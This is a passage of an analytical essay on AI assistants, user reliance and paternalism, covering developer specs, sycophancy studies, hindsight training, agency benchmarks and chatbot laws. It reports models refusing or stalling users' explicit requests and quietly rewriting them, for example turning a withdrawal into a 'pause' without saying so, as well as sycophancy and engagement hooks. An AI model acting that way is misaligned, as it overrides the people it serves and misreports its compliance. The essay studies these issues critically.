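Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and support. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and these people can strike, leave or refuse. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Each step in that direction can still make sense to whoever takes it. A company that automates a department saves money, and an official who lets AI draft a regulation may get a better one. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies that have automated use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues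 think the shift could eventually become irreversible.

People could each endorse delegating work to AI even if doing so leaves them all worse off. Suppose that 100 million people each gain $100 a month by delegating, but that each person's delegation also weakens everyone's bargaining position, costing each of them $0.000002 a month. If they all delegate, each person gains $100 a month and loses $200. But anyone who held back would give up $100 to save herself a fraction of a cent, so she could know all this, think it over carefully, and still endorse her own delegation.

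The figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real loss is larger or smaller than the gain. The loss would also be harder to detect than the trap on Instagram. Students can put a price on being left out because they know how it feels, but few people could say what a slight loss of collective bargaining power was worth to them. By the time they noticed it, they might have little power left.

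One reply is that people would keep their formal powers. They could still vote, own shares and go to court, and AI systems that did what their owners asked would presumably carry out those decisions. Many retired people have influence without paid work. But the institutions that protect them depend on other people's work. Many families also own few shares, and it isn't clear how long voters could make a government listen if it no longer needed anything from them.

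Good AI advisers might also warn people in time and help them negotiate a solution. This would be an advantage people lacked in earlier collective problems, since millions of people can't easily bargain without help. In the example, though, people already know what is happening. A warning would do no good without some way to enforce an agreement, which usually takes a law or a treaty.

Sceptics can also point out that people have delegated to bureaucracies, companies and experts for centuries, yet ordinary people in many countries have more influence now than their ancestors did. This is the strongest evidence against the claim, but it comes from a period when those institutions still depended on human labour. Its relevance to AI depends on why institutions became more responsive. This history offers little reassurance if governments extended the vote mainly because they needed soldiers and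 workers, but more if they did so mainly because people came to believe in equality, since those beliefs might survive automation.

Some people may not mind having less influence if they are richer, healthier and freer to do as they please, and they could endorse such a world much as the nun endorses her vow. But the nun chose a particular convent and knew which orders she would refuse, whereas nobody would have chosen this arrangement as a whole. If the institutions treated everyone well, their citizens would be like the slave with the kindly master. Each of them might approve of every task she had handed over and still have no way to object if the treatment got worse.

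## Building and regulating assistants to meet the test

Developers decide what an assistant does when a user asks for help that she might later wish she hadn't relied on, though changing how a chatbot answers can't restore a society's bargaining power. The assistant can infer what she would endorse from what she has said, ask her, or follow a default its developer has chosen for all users. It can't have her spend two weeks without AI and get a briefing on the research before it replies.

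### Inferring, asking and defaulting

The programmer asks for code, runs it and never asks how it works, so she probably just wants code. But if she mentioned last month that she hopes to review other people's work one day, she may also want to learn to find faults, because a reviewer has to. The assistant might then write the code and point out where it is most likely to fail.

The assistant could also ask the programmer whether she wants working code or practice at finding faults. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 programmers would prefer the practice, and that each of them loses a useful hour of it a day when the assistant just hands over working code. Asking all 1,000 once, at ten seconds each, would take less than three hours in total and could save 50 hours of practice a day. Asking before each of forty daily requests would take 111 hours a day, more than twice what it could save. These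 figures are invented, but they suggest that an assistant should ask about a habit once and remember the answer.

Inference works badly for the man with the family messages, because nothing he types reveals the fact most likely to change his mind, which is that his daughter has stopped confiding in him. The assistant would do better to ask him questions. When he wants three warm sentences for his bereaved brother, for example, it could ask what he remembers about the person who died. Answering would make him do some of the thinking that Vallor counts as moral practice, and it would probably improve the letter. If he tells the assistant to just write something, it should do as he asks.

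The woman's companion is poorly placed to ask her whether she talks to it too much, because its wording could sway her answer. It would be better for the companion to say goodnight by default when she does. This default can be justified without knowing what she would conclude on reflection, because she can keep typing if she wants to stay.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic mostly relies on Claude to infer when dependence isn't in a person's interest, either from a stated wish to learn or from other signs. But Claude is supposed to avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way.

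OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), relies more on defaults. It tells models to assume that people have a weak preference for self-actualization, among other things, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption must never override instructions. A model may push back if a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect their final decision.

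The two companies' examples of learning differ in whose wishes count. Anthropic's depends on what the person has said she wants. In OpenAI's, a developer has set up a mathematics tutor to give hints, and a pupil of about fourteen tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because developers' instructions take priority over users'. That seems right for a school, where adults have decided that the pupil should learn algebra. Giving only hints would be harder to defend if the programmer had a deadline and her employer had decided that she needed the practice.

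OpenAI also gives users less say than Anthropic does over emotional support. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees it as a companion. OpenAI placed the section at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can override it. Anthropic also wants users to have other sources of support, but leaves more to Claude's judgment.

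OpenAI has decided to prevent harm from this kind of dependence even when the user would endorse it, so a woman who had thought carefully about her life and wanted an AI to be her only confidant couldn't get the company's consent by explaining her reasons. It has gone further for teenagers, with principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and more detail in August 2026 about which kinds of relationship with a teenager are appropriate. Restricting teenagers is easier to reconcile with endorsement on reflection, because a teenager may grow into an adult who objects to the dependence, and that adult can't be consulted yet.

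### Whether the models comply

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI reports that a model it introduced in October 2025 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, apparently across several kinds of sensitive conversation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company also committed to including emotional reliance in its basic safety tests for future models.

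These are useful commitments, but a percentage fall doesn't show how many bad responses remain. OpenAI also set the standard the responses had to meet. A model that sent every lonely user to a therapist might do well on such a test but annoy people who already have one.

In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller change that may matter more to everyday use. It updated one of its models to end answers with fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the hook that kept people talking to Jessie in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, so cutting back on them is some evidence that a company will give up phrasing that could prolong conversations. OpenAI hasn't said whether the change reduced how much people talk to the model, or by how much.

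Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more detailed results about sycophancy. In a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, researchers found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure may partly reflect politeness, since people who discuss their faith don't usually want an argument about it. Claude was also sycophantic more often in conversations where people pushed back (18%) than in those where they didn't (9%).

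Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's written principles. Because the grade didn't depend on the user's approval, a response gained nothing by flattering the user. The company then had its new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to this training, because much else changed between the two models.

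Progress is difficult because a developer who wants users to like its assistant has a reason to stop short of honesty they might later be grateful for. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave its 4.5 models a broad set of old conversations to continue and measured how often they corrected course. Opus did so in 10% of cases, Sonnet in 16.5% and Haiku in 37%. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, so the low rates are hard to interpret, but the differences between models are informative. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced it in Opus.

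### Waiting for the consequences

One way round this is to ask people for their verdict later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes what it calls reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary training on human feedback, a shopper might rate a chatbot highly for saying that a television has the feature she wants. She finds out that it doesn't only when she gets it home, and by then the chatbot has its reward. Liang and colleagues change the order:

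1. The chatbot advises the shopper.
2. A model simulates what happens next, such as her buying the television and trying to use the feature.
3. The rater sees this outcome and only then judges the advice.
4. Training rewards the chatbot according to that judgment.

In tests on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses, chatbots trained this way served users better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues also argue that the method can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world, because the chatbot can no longer get a high rating just by making the rater expect a good outcome.

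This is an improvement for the man with the letters, because a rater who saw his daughter withdraw would mark down an assistant that had written every reply. But somebody would have to think of simulating the daughter, and a model that can predict what a shopper will find when she plugs in a television may be much worse at predicting what will happen in a family over ten years.

Rating in hindsight could make things worse for the woman. If the rater judges her three years with the companion as she would judge them now, the companion gets a high score for having changed what she wants. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, hindsight moves training towards final reward, which favours influencing people's preferences. Hindsight can correct people's mistaken predictions, but if their values have changed, the ratings reflect the new ones. A developer could partly fix this by showing raters what she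 had originally wanted from the app as well as how she turned out.

### Measuring support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests several of the relevant behaviours. It uses AI models to write users' requests and grade assistants' replies on six criteria: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Overall, the assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models had the highest overall support but the lowest scores for avoiding value manipulation, so a single score would have hidden a serious weakness.

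A high score also doesn't show that users would endorse the behaviour. Encouraging someone to learn is good if she wants to learn, but a nuisance if she just wants to rename her photographs. To test for endorsement, a benchmark would need to include pairs of users who make the same request for different reasons, and credit only assistants that treat them differently. It should also check whether the assistant does the task, because an assistant that asks thoughtful questions and leaves every important decision to the user may look respectful but never write the email she asked for.

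### Making people think first

Some designs make the user do part of the work before she gets an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. An assistant might ask for her own answer first, or make her wait before showing its suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that trained its assistant on user ratings would therefore tend to remove these designs, even though some users might have endorsed them on reflection.

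The benefits also vary between people. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reviews evidence that cognitive forcing helps most among people who enjoy thinking hard. In one study, people engaged with it when they felt able to work out the answer themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. The people who most need cognitive forcing may therefore benefit least from it. An expert who can judge the AI's advice immediately may find waiting for it tedious.

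Help that fades as a person improves seems better suited to this. A programmer learning a new library might get whole solutions in the first week, solutions with gaps in the second, and comments on her own attempts in the third. Educational psychologists have long used worked examples in this way, and have found that guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who know the subject. Fading therefore addresses the expert's complaint, provided the assistant can tell who is an expert.

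de Jong points out that this assessment has a cost, because the system now decides how much help a professional needs with her own development. People may also learn to click through the prompts without thinking. If they don't, they may come to reflect only when the software tells them to, and this would itself be a kind of deskilling. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, so nobody knows which of these happens over a year. An employer who pays for speed may not wait to find out, particularly if a rival's assistant answers at once.

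For someone like the programmer, the sensible version is probably a practice mode she can switch on and off. This gives her more choice and less protection than a system that decided for her, and she may never switch it on.

### The objection from paternalism

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that once people distinguish what someone wants from what her "real" self wants, others can overrule her and claim to be carrying out her own wishes. All these measures raise that suspicion, because an assistant that acts on what a user would endorse on reflection seems to do the same. For example, when she asks for a letter, it might teach her to write one instead because a better-informed version of her would supposedly prefer that.

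She can't easily prove the guess wrong, either, because if she objects, the developer can reply that she hasn't reflected enough. A busybody has to argue with her in person, but an assistant can apply the same guess to millions of people, many of whom won't notice.

An assistant's maker also benefits from guessing in its own favour about what users would endorse. A company that sells subscriptions gains from concluding that users would endorse more use, while one that fears lawsuits gains from concluding that they would rather talk to somebody else. OpenAI recognises this problem in pricing. It tells its models not to pursue revenue, and to avoid steering people towards a paid plan unless it clearly fits their needs, because of the potential conflict of interest. Guesses about reliance involve the same conflict, but it is harder to spot.

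Evidence of assistants overruling people has started to appear. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models spend ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee. The executive, played by another model, then asked for an email or announcement that went against the conversation so far, without explaining the change. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130.

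In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude didn't write the text, it asked the executive to explain or reconsider. A good colleague who had spent an hour hearing why Alex had to go might do that too. But a colleague who refused to send the email until she was satisfied would have taken over the decision. Under Anthropic's guidance, which is to object and then do it the user's way, Claude could have asked its question but would then have had to write the email.

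Other models only appeared to obey. In another test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did as she asked. In 36, the model wrote an email that described her decision as a pause or a delay.

Yang then tested how this affects people in a scenario with 360 American adults. Participants backed a start-up, used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later told the assistant to write another letter withdrawing their money. The assistant's replies were scripted. When it complied, 88.3% sent the withdrawal. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, 75% sent that letter, and 11 of those 45 people still said afterwards that they wanted to withdraw. On average, participants thought this assistant had questioned their decision no more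 than the compliant one had.

The investment was imaginary, and the models were holding people to what they had said before, not predicting what they would endorse on reflection. But an assistant that acted on such predictions would also rely on a user's past statements, and could make the same mistake if she had changed her mind.

### Settings, overrides and audits

The best reply to the objection is to let people decide in advance when the assistant should resist them. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to provide complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant had overruled the latest request, but the programmer had authorized it to do so.

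He might have been less delighted if he'd had only an hour left before a deadline. A rule he could cancel instantly would give him little protection against laziness, and one he couldn't cancel might get him fired. A reasonable compromise is to let him cancel the rule at any time but have the change take effect the next morning, or to allow him one exemption a week for emergencies. The woman could lock her companion after midnight on similar terms.

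Settings protect only the people who use them. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, note that often fewer than 10% of online survey respondents open optional explanations, even when they need them. Most users would probably keep the developer's default settings, so the choice of defaults still matters a great deal. Asking new users one plain question would reach more people than offering a settings menu would.

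Developers could also make it easy to override the assistant, but Yang's results show that this isn't enough. People can't override a change they don't notice, so an assistant that departs from a request has to say so outside the document it has written. In the versions where the assistant openly questioned the withdrawal, or asked whether people wanted its opinion first, they could still get the letter by repeating or confirming the request. Yet only 47% to 61% sent it, compared with 88.3% when the assistant complied.

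Some of them may have been glad of the chance to reconsider. When asked at the end, 43.3% of people with the obedient assistant had also gone back to preferring a suspension. The experiment can't distinguish people who reconsidered from people who gave up, which is a good reason to save such interruptions for decisions that are hard to undo.

Neither settings nor overrides remove the conflict of interest. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional and gives it similar discretion, without the accountability that justifies such discretion for professionals. A doctor can lose her licence or be sued over a bad judgment. The writers also think the constitution describes values but not who sets them or who answers for mistakes.

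An outside auditor could supply some of the missing accountability. She would sample cases in which the assistant had guessed what a user would endorse, then ask those users a few months later, if possible after a break from the assistant, whether the guess was right. Honest mistakes should not consistently favour the company, so if 90 of every 100 wrong guesses kept people on the product, it would be fair to suspect the company of guessing to suit itself. The auditor would still depend on what users say, with the problems that involves, but she wouldn't have to decide how anyone ought to live. She would need the company's records and its users' consent, and few companies are likely to share the records or seek consent unless a law makes them.

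### What the laws require

Three laws now apply to products like the companion, and none of them asks whether users would endorse their reliance.

| Law | In force since | Main requirements | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, EU AI Act | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques, and no exploiting people's age, disability or social situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Harm, caused by deception or exploitation |
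| SB 243, California | January 2026 | Tell people they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise; have a procedure for users at risk of suicide; remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | Deception about what the chatbot is, and harm to vulnerable users |
| Rules on human-like AI services, China | July 2026 | In the December 2025 draft: don't aim to cause dependence or replace social life; suggest a break after two hours; let users leave easily; step in if they seem addicted | Dependence itself |

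The European ban comes closest to the idea of endorsement, because its rule on manipulation covers only techniques that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. It can also apply when a system distorts behaviour without anyone intending it to, which avoids part of the problem of manipulation without a manipulator. But the rule requires significant harm, and a person may on reflection reject something that does not harm her that much. A hook that keeps her talking for another minute and a half almost certainly falls below the threshold, and a regulator would struggle to prove the combined effect of ten thousand of them on her.

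California's law would hardly affect the woman, because she is an adult, knows her companion is an AI, and isn't suicidal. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does let people sue if a violation injures them, so it provides some of the accountability that Wimmer and colleagues found missing, though only for the duties it imposes.

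China's draft went furthest. A companion that begged her to stay would probably have broken the draft's rule against obstructing users who want to leave. Yet the draft also directed providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. To do this, a company has to watch its users closely, and it could use what it learns about who is lonely just as well to keep them using the product. It would also have to decide which attachments are excessive, the kind of guess Berlin warned about.

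The programmer and the man with the letters fall outside all of this, and probably should. A law against letting software write one's condolences would be absurd, and no inspector could tell which programmers had stopped understanding their code. Legislators can do more by protecting people's ability to act on their own conclusions. They could require companies to honour the limits users set, tell users about messages designed to keep them talking, and end the conversation when a user says goodbye. Under such a law, the woman could still talk until two in the morning, but only if she kept the conversation going herself.
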